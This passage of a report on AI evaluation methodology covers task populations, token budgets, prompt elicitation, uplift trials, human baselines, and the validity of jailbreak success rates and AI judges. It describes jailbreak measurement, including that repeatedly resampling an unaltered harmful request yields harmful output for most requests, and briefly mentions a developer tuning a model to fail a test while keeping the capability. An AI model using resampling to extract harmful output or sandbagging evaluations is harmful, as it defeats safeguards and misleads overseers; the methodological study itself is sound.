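When the judge could only answer yes or no, the small model was better at detecting exposure and worse at detecting manifestation. When the judge gave a confidence score, and Shin worded its instructions for each question, the two tools were about equal on exposure and the judge was much better on manifestation. Switching between the two questions changed the gap between the tools by about 0.2 with either kind of answer, but the ranking reversed only with yes-or-no answers. The manifestation result is less certain because an AI judge also supplied the labels, and two large models may simply agree with each other. Shin says the next step is to use labels checked by humans. Still, an auditor who chooses a detector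 by its published score should check which question the detector was scored on.

### A benchmark is a sample of tasks

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its result is meant to describe. It often isn't a random sample, because its mix of tasks depends on what its builders could collect.

In an example from Binette and Reiter, which of two models does better depends on how hard the tasks are. They used a benchmark of 494 requests to format text in a particular way, such as a given file format. They sorted the requests into three equal groups by how well a range of language models did on them, and set aside the hardest group because open models almost always failed it. On the easier of the two remaining groups, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88 percent of requests and Mistral 7B Instruct on 80 percent. On the harder one, Mistral did better, with 45 percent to Llama's 36 percent.

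Which model is better overall depends on how much of the population is easy. If a share *e* is easy and the rest is hard, Llama's success rate is 36 + 52*e* percent and Mistral's is 45 + 35*e* percent. Llama is better when *e* is above 9/17, or about 53 percent.

| Share of easy requests | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.4% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 55.5% |

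Two teams with different mixes would rank the models differently, however many tasks they used. (The example is better as an illustration than as a finding about these two models. With about 165 requests in each group, the nine-point gap on the hard ones could be due to chance.)

Binette and Reiter blame the vague target, since nobody had said which formatting requests the benchmark should represent and a plain average doesn't show the mix behind it. They suggest defining a probability distribution of requests, for example with templates that evaluators sample at random. If no single mix suits every use, evaluators can test several narrow populations of requests and report a result for each. Auditors can make comparison easier still by publishing a success rate for each group of tasks, so readers can reweight the rates to match the mix they care about.

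Reweighting only works if both teams group tasks the same way. Groups based on how well current models perform will shift as models improve. Grouping tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them is more stable, though rough.

A task population also covers a limited range. The longest task in AISI's suite of short attacks takes a person 12 hours. Once a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did, the suite can't show how quickly the model's success rate would fall on longer ones.

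### Effort changes the answer

Research cited by AISI indicates that good elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An audit that doesn't state its elicitation effort therefore leaves a large part of its target undefined. This effort includes the prompts, tools, budget, number of attempts and any tuning the auditors did beforehand.

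Among measures of effort, the token limit has the best evidence of affecting results. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with the security company Irregular in which models had 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

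AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If success rises with the logarithm of the token budget, it gains 5.4 points per doubling, and a team that stopped at 10 million tokens would get 17.5 percent. Three careful teams could therefore report 5, 17.5 and 30 percent for the same model. A single run at the largest budget is affordable, at about $10 on average and at most $60, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. AISI also cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

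Larger token budgets also helped on long attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Outside cybersecurity, results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than usual on five other benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold throughout.

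| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 on its own scale |

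The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Budgets still matter on the two software benchmarks, where the gains were small because the usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on those benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

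A low token limit also changes the set of tasks being tested, even if no one intends it to, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that tasks that take a skilled person longer also need more tokens. The task The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token budget affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures the length of cyber task, in human time, that a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. For the best recent models, this was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60 percent steeper at the higher budget. However, if the longest task in the suite still takes 12 hours, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

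Irregular proposes that auditors choose a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most tasks, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible choice for an auditor who wants to know what the capability would cost in practice, but the model can do more with a larger budget, which a rich attacker could afford. To measure the limit of what a model can do, AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", at which the set of tasks the model can solve has stopped growing.

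Teams can compare results more easily if they report success at several token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues record the number of tokens at which each run first succeeded. With such records, a team that ran to 50 million tokens can work out its result at 10 million and compare it with another team's result at that budget. This assumes that the agent had no information about its token limit, which might have changed how it used its tokens.

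Auditors need to specify how tokens are divided among runs as well as the total, because a model can spend 10 million tokens on one long run or on ten short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate short runs helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks in which the model keeps working in one environment. How to combine several attempts into one score is a separate choice. Some limits are set in turns or hours instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that SWE-Bench Pro's limit of 250 turns corresponds to about 16 million tokens, and a limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench to about 7.3 million. Auditors who use such limits should log the tokens as well.

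Auditors have to tune on different tasks from the ones they test on. If an auditor tries twenty prompts on the test tasks and reports the best result, that result is partly luck. The Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test, and it calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and most serious mistakes. But splitting the tasks reduces precision. If Team B kept only 50 of its 200 tasks for the final test, its margin of error would double from about seven points to about 14. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and Team B would do better to collect additional tasks for tuning.

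### The same prompt for every model, or the best for each?

Auditors who compare several models have to decide whether to treat them identically or to elicit the best performance from each. Identical treatment rules out differences in test setup as an explanation for differences in scores, which is why ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for models from every company.

One reason to use best effort is that identical treatment can still favour some models. For example, OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as they work, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions they were not trained for. METR (2024) gives two further reasons in its guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities. First, once a model is widely available, many users will try many ways to get more out of it. Second, a developer could adjust a model to fail a particular test while keeping most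 of the underlying capability, and auditors who try to elicit that capability are harder to fool.

The Network takes a position between the two. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the goal. If evaluators want to know what a model can do, they learn little from a prompt that works badly for that model.

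This is right, but "best effort" leaves open how much effort each model gets. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows the danger with embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. A public leaderboard for these models lets contributors choose their own prompts. The researchers could make any of the six models they tested rank first, including the one that had been last, by giving it its best prompt and all the others their worst. The ranking also changed in the less extreme case where the other models kept their default prompts, which could easily happen if only one developer helps the auditors.

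Auditors could compromise by letting prompts differ between models while fixing the procedure for choosing them and the effort it uses. The target is then a model's success rate on the task population, with the prompt and settings chosen by a stated procedure within a stated budget. Every model has the same chance of getting a good prompt, and a second team can run the same procedure.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this idea by applying the same prompting methods to six models on seven benchmarks. Two of the methods search automatically for good instructions or worked examples, with the number of trials fixed at 16 for one and 13 for the other. The search never used the test questions, and the same software scored every answer. With the best method for each model, accuracy rose by six points on average,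 ranging from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for the small Qwen3 4B. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 percent with the standard prompt but trailed by 78.4 to 80.6 with the best prompts.

Aali and colleagues seem to have picked the best method by its test scores, which slightly inflates every model's score. But on MMLU-Pro, Claude also leads when both models use any one of the three more elaborate methods, so the change in ranking there does not depend on that selection. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the six models rank in the same order under every method. Fixing the rule instead of the prompt therefore seems to affect the gaps between models and the rankings on single benchmarks more than the overall order.

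Asking the models to reason step by step, the cheapest method, raised the average from 61.4 to 66.2 percent, and the automatic searches brought it only to 66.3. The questions were short and most of the models were older ones without built-in reasoning, so agents on long tasks may well respond differently.

Equal effort can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, one of the automatic prompt searches cut Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7 to 56.5 percent. It had only 35 questions for training and 35 for validation, far fewer than the 200 it is designed for. A good rule would therefore require enough tuning tasks and keep the default prompt unless the new one scores higher on them.

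The settlement leaves auditors to decide what "equal" means, since equal numbers of trials, tokens, dollars and staff hours favour different models. They also have to say whether a developer's own tools are allowed, because a larger budget may not make up for a poor scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC Prize's Standard harness cost $26,098, while it scored much higher with OpenAI's own context management for $18,817.

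A fixed rule and budget are better than a fixed prompt for comparing models, provided auditors publish both. They are less suitable for finding out how dangerous one model could be, because a model that needs twice as much tuning as another to write a working exploit is just as dangerous if an attacker is willing to do that tuning. To assess that danger, auditors should keep tuning until more effort stops helping, even if some models need more effort than others, and report how much effort they used.

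## Compared with what?

Team B's 41 percent is an absolute score, which doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker. A free scanning program might solve 38 percent of the same tasks, or none of them. Comparing the model's success rate with the program's gives a contrast, which is a different target. If *s* is the success rate with the system and *c* is the rate with the comparator, here the scanning program, the absolute score is *s* and the contrast is either the difference *s* − *c* or the ratio *s* / *c*.

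When evaluators compare people who have an AI system with people who don't, they usually call the difference "uplift", but they use the word in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND means any gain in human performance from access to AI, and AISI means help to people who want to cause harm. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means a gain from one version of a model to the next.

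Even when two audits use the same definition, they can agree on a system's score and disagree on its uplift. Suppose Teams C and D each give 100 beginners the same chatbot, give another 100 a computer without it, and assign everyone the same task.

| | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|
| What the control group had | Search engine with AI answers blocked | Ordinary search engine, AI answers included |
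| Success with the chatbot | 60% | 60% |
| Success in the control group | 30% | 48% |
| Difference (95% interval) | 30 points (17 to 43) | 12 points (−2 to 26) |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Team C would report that the chatbot doubles beginners' success, and Team D would report that it has no statistically significant effect. Both would be right, because they asked different questions.

### Which comparator for which decision

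| Comparator | What the contrast measures | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| People working without AI | The whole effect of giving people the system | Whether an organisation should adopt it |
| People with internet search | What the system adds to information anyone can find | Whether a release would help people do harm |
| Skilled professionals | How close the system, or a beginner using it, comes to expert work | Whether to hand over expert work, or treat the model as "expert-level" under a safety policy |
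| An earlier model | What changed with the new release | Whether existing safeguards are still enough |
| The same model with safeguards on | How much the safeguards hold back | Whether a developer can rely on them |
| A simple automated baseline | What the system adds to cheap existing software | Whether attackers or defenders gain anything new |

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a small randomised study in which five participants tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, either by hand or with an AI agent. The agent saved them time and helped them get past obstacles. But the researchers had no verified results to check against beyond those in the papers, so they couldn't tell whether the agent also made the work more accurate.

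For misuse, the usual comparator is internet search, because attackers already have it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes uplift as relative to a "status quo" such as an internet search. Some developers' rules are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which a model crosses if it gives a non-expert "material uplift" towards a weapon of mass destruction beyond "other publicly available research or tools". The paper criticises the developer for not saying how much uplift is material.

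The comparator in that threshold is also a problem, because publicly available tools include the AI models already on the market. On this reading, a developer only has to compare each new model with the last one. If ten successive releases each multiply beginners' success rate by 1.2, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the rate by about six, for instance from 5 percent to 31 percent. Developers therefore need a fixed comparator as well as the most recent one.

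Comparing a model with an earlier one is inexpensive because it needs no human participants, but auditors have to run both models afresh under the same conditions. If they reuse an old score, the difference between the scores will also reflect any changes to the test since then. A simple baseline, such as a scanning program or an older model that gets many attempts at each task, is also inexpensive. If the scanning program solves 38 percent of Team B's tasks, most of the 41 percent that the model solves may be tasks that attackers could already automate.

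*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for people with the AI. The score for the AI alone can change how readers interpret the uplift. If beginners succeed 30 percent of the time alone and 60 percent with a model, the uplift is 30 points. But if the model alone succeeds 70 percent of the time, the beginners are lowering its success rate, and a beginner who let it do the whole task would gain 40 points.

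### A randomised trial with beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, although none involved a dangerous virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups got safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group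 each came from.

Hong and colleagues based their analysis plan on ICH's framework, so every part of the target is on record.

| Part of the target | In the trial |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods |
| System under test | Current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, plus the internet |
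| Comparator | The internet with AI tools blocked, forums read-only and no messages to other people |
| Outcome | Completing all three tasks of the core sequence within the eight weeks |
| Deviations | People who dropped out or broke the protocol still count in the group they were assigned to |
| Summary measure | Difference between the two groups' completion rates |

Participants could switch between models, and Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. The result therefore describes access to the models three companies offered that summer, rather than to one fixed model.

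Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference is −1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no uplift on its main target, but it can't rule out that the models doubled the completion rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

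The group with language models did better on four of the five single tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with the models and 55.3 percent without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (P = 0.025). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, and neither result meets it.

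After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a "typical" task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the effect is positive. This estimate concerns a new participant's success on one new task of the same kind, while the main result concerns completion of a whole sequence, so the two don't contradict each other. The estimate is less secure than the main result because Hong and colleagues did not plan the analysis in advance and five tasks are a small sample from which to generalise. However, their step-by-step records also suggest a positive effect, since a larger share of the group with language models had got that far at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

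With another comparator, the same eight weeks of work would have answered a different question:

- If the control group had kept the AI answers in its search engine, the trial would have measured what chatbots add to the search that many people already use.
- With trained technicians as the comparator, it would have shown how far beginners with AI fall short of professional work.
- With models from 2024, it would have measured a year of progress in AI.
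- With the same models and their safety classifiers on, it would have measured how much the classifiers hold beginners back.
- With a fixed set of instructional videos, it would have tested whether an interactive model is better than good demonstrations. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so the answer could well be no.

The control group also had no one to ask, because Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging to study beginners without outside help. A beginner outside the study who can phone a friend with a biology degree has a higher *c* and probably gains less from a chatbot.

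### Why published uplift figures don't line up

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks since 2023. In a 2024 exercise, 15 teams planned attacks using either the web alone or the web and a language model, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. OpenAI found at most a mild effect among 50 experts and 50 students. Another trial found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. A study of 57 novices working only on computers found that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate.

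These studies are a poor basis for ranking their models by danger, because they differ in tasks, participants and outcomes, and because the control group's success rate limits how high the uplift ratio can go. A ratio reported without that rate is therefore close to useless. Success rates cannot exceed 100 percent, so a ratio of 4.16 is possible only if the control group's rate is 24 percent or less. In Hong and colleagues' cell-growing task, 55.3 percent of the control group succeeded, so even a perfect assistant could not have produced a ratio above 1.81.

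### Human baselines

A human baseline is a measurement of how well or how fast people do the same tasks as the AI system. The Network points out that a baseline lets readers judge whether a score of 10 percent is strong or poor, and says it should be statistically robust. Many baselines would not meet that standard. If three of five professionals solve a task, their success rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 88 percent, so a model that solves the task 75 percent of the time may or may not be better than professionals.

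*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but they were inconsistent about many others, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

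Pay and tools belong on the list too. People who receive a flat fee per task earn more per hour if they give up early, which lowers the human score and makes the model look better by comparison. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the human baseline has AI assistance. It is unusual for a programmer in 2026 to work without AI, so an audit that rates a model "as good as a professional" needs to specify which tools the professional used.

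The time people take to do a task is harder to measure than their success rate. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the other 26. If people need half as long for those 26 tasks as METR estimated, models that can do them have a much shorter time horizon than reported.

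Measured times can also mislead if they leave out people who fail. Suppose ten professionals attempt a task with a limit of eight hours. Six finish in an average of five hours, and four run out of time. An auditor who averages only the successes will call it a five-hour task, although the average for all ten is at least 6.2 hours.

Uplift studies also have trouble finding participants who resemble the people of concern. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most such studies to recruit college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. It also suggests a rule of thumb that the number of participants given the AI should be one divided by the probability that an attacker would stop using the AI after a failed attempt. If that probability is 10 percent, ten participants are enough.

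Ten people may be enough to observe how beginners use a model and where they get stuck, but they are too few to estimate the difference between two groups. One 2025 laboratory pilot in the list of uplift studies had five people in each group. In a trial that small, even four successes in the model group and one in the comparison group would be weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about one time in ten.

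### How "internet only" drifts

To keep AI away from the control group, Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots, AI summaries in search engines, and AI features on ordinary websites such as Reddit. If a later team gives its control group "the internet" without these blocks, that group will have some AI assistance, even if the team's report describes the control condition in the same words.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees described baselines that keep shifting and controls that are hard to specify. Paskov and colleagues say that older fields also face the problem of choosing controls, but that the standard remedies don't work well enough for language models. One solution from the interviews is for the field to agree on conventions for baselines and control groups.

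Suppose the control group drifts, so that a share *a* of it uses AI and benefits as much as the people assigned to use it. The control group's rate rises from *c* to *c* + *a*(*s* − *c*), and the measured difference shrinks to (1 − *a*)(*s* − *c*). Team C's difference of 30 points would fall to Team D's 12 if 60 percent of its control group used the chatbot. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only 4 of 76 people in the control group reported using AI tools, in at most a quarter of their sessions, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. These results depend on participants admitting that they broke the rules.

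The control group may also change over time. People who do all their research with chatbots may search the web less well than people did in 2022, so taking the chatbots away could lower *c* and make the uplift look larger.

Auditors can keep the comparator fixed or let it change over time. A fixed comparator, such as search with all AI blocked, keeps the target the same for years and can show how much AI in total has changed what beginners can do, but it describes fewer and fewer real people. A changing comparator, such as whatever the public can use on the day of the test, is the right one for deciding whether one more release makes a difference, but its results from different years have different targets.

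The best solution is to include both as separate control groups. With 153 participants, each of three groups would have 51 people instead of about 76, so the estimates would be less precise, with intervals about a fifth wider. But analysts could indirectly compare the results of trials that share a frozen control group.

Either way, later teams can match a comparator only if they know what it was. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting an effect that has a slot for the comparator and another for the study period. "The internet" is too short an entry for that slot. A usable description covers:

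- the dates of the sessions and the search engines by name, with their AI answers on or off;
- the resources that participants could use freely, could only read or could not use at all (Hong and colleagues published such a list, with their reasons);
- how the team blocked the rest, how it tested the blocks, and how many people got round them;
- any help that participants could get from other people;
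- their experience with the subject and with AI, and any training (Hong and colleagues gave both groups four hours of training in language models before the random draw);
- their time, pay and equipment;
- the number of people in the control group and the number who succeeded.

The team should also run a fixed set of searches at the start and end of the trial and save the pages that come back. Anyone planning a new trial can then repeat the searches and see how much AI-written text the control group would now get.

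## How are outcomes scored and summarised?

After the runs, an audit team has to decide which of them succeeded and summarise the verdicts in one number. Both decisions are part of the target, and teams make them differently. Some of the best evidence comes from research on jailbreaks, where researchers usually compare ways of attacking a model's safeguards by their attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal is one harmful request, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow at each.

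### When two success rates can be compared

Suppose a new attack succeeds on 65 percent of requests and an older one on 40 percent. A researcher who concludes that the new attack is better is claiming that the result would hold for requests outside the test, and that this success rate is a sensible way to judge attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a comparison with medical trials, where comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

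They give two conditions which together are enough to make a comparison meaningful:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the true quantities behind the two rates would support the claim if somebody knew them exactly.
- **Measurement validity:** each reported rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to measure.

To check either condition, a reader has to know what the true quantities are. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things:

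- the success criteria, meaning what kind of response to a given request counts as harmful;
- the distribution of goals, meaning the full range of harmful requests and how much weight each has;
- the conditions, meaning the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

An auditor would call the goals the task population, and the conditions cover the system under test and the elicitation. The success criteria are separate from the judge, which applies them and makes mistakes. Precise criteria can still be useless. If researchers counted every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, any judge could apply the rule perfectly, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

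A set of test requests can fail in a similar way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They found that complying with one request would clearly break the rules, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could do something. The earlier study reported attack success rates above 80 percent in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated them as a failure of OpenAI's policy.

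Comparisons between categories can also mislead. If a model complies more often with requests for adult content than for hate speech, the adult requests may have been easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of what users really ask, because the rates would then describe behaviour in ordinary use.

### One success in 392 attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues' main case concerns two attacks, here called method A and method B. An earlier study tested both on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, reported success rates of 0.89 for method A and 0.31 for method B, and concluded that method A was more effective. For each request, method A collected 392 responses and method B collected one. Method A therefore succeeded if, in effect, at least one of 392 responses was harmful. (Strictly, a scoring program picked the most promising response and the judge saw only that one, but Chouldechova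 and colleagues found that this lowers the rate only modestly.)

The effect of extra attempts is easy to work out. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a request gets a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts (*p* = 0.01), the probability of at least one success in *k* = 392 attempts is 1 − (0.99)^392, or about 0.98, so the request looks almost certain to succeed.

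| Chance of success in one attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

Method A may still be the better attack, but comparing 0.89 with 0.31 doesn't show that it is. A fairer test would give both methods 392 attempts at each request.

If extra attempts help this much, a study has to show that an attack does better than repeating the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 attack methods and put each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. At least one response was harmful for 83 percent of the requests. In the original study, which allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best method reached 88 percent on this model, with a margin of four points, and most of the others stayed below 60. The original study also tested unaltered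 requests as a baseline, but it tried each only once and got 31 percent. The 83 and 88 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different judges and the resampling result depends on the sampling settings. Still, repetition is a strong baseline, and comparison with a one-attempt baseline makes almost any method with 50 attempts look effective.

The formula converts a one-attempt rate into a best-of-*k* rate for a single request, so it can't be applied to a rate averaged over many requests. Suppose two models both give harmful answers in 20 percent of single attempts. The first does so with probability 0.2 on every request, so its best-of-50 rate is practically 100 percent. The second always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, so its best-of-50 rate is still 20 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this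 in their own runs. Under most of the settings they tried, the one-attempt rate on Llama 2 13B Chat stayed near 20 percent while the best-of-49 rate varied widely, depending on how many requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none.

The same name can also refer to different measures. Some jailbreak studies use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works. Others use it for the success rate of the best attack across all requests. If one attack works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the rate is 100 percent by the first definition and 50 percent by the second.

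### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Suppose now that two audits allow the same number of attempts and draw on the same tasks. The judge can still make their results differ. Let *α* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Real successes make up a share *α* of all responses and real failures make up 1 − *α*, so the rate an audit should expect to report is

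TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

This equals *α* for every value of *α* only if the judge never makes a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on both. The TPR and FPR below follow from their figures.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
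| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System Y appears 14 points less safe only because the judge errs differently on the two systems. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems and is equally accurate on both.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who noticed that two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. The same researchers also scored their attack on two other models. Using a rule-based judge, they measured success rates of 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using a ChatGPT judge, they measured 64 and 36 percent, which reverses the order of the two models.

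False positives matter most when the behaviour is rare. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 turns a true rate of 2 percent into a reported 6.7 percent, and most of the reported successes are false positives. Best-of-*k* scoring makes this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 98 percent chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless responses, so a completely safe model would appear almost completely unsafe. Real judges probably repeat the same mistakes on similar responses, which would reduce the effect. Even so, an auditor who reports a best-of-*k* rate should have people check the flagged responses.

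### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the TPR and FPR are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

*α* = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System X and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System Y. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. Auditors estimate the TPR and FPR by having people label a sample of responses that the judge has also scored. The method treats the human labels as correct, so auditors need a way to settle disagreements between labellers.

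The correction makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is the sum of one term from the scored responses and two from the human labels, divided by (TPR − FPR)². Suppose the judge scores 200 of System Y's responses, and people label 100 real successes and 100 real failures. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95 percent margin is about 14 percentage points around the corrected rate, compared with about seven around the raw rate. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of responses, the margin around the corrected rate would be about nine points. If people graded a random sample of 200 responses themselves, without the judge, the margin would be seven points.

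With a judge this weak, the correction is a poor use of 200 human labels. Another method, PPI++, starts with the success rate in the human labels and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on the labelled ones. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse. With the same 200 labels and unlimited scored responses, the margin would be about 5.5 points.

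The older correction seems to have one advantage, since auditors could estimate the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, with Mistral Large judging how two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

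| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, same human labels for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with shared labels moved the estimate further from the truth and left it with the wrong sign. Youden's *J* (TPR minus FPR), which measures judge quality, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Using separate labels removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the difference.

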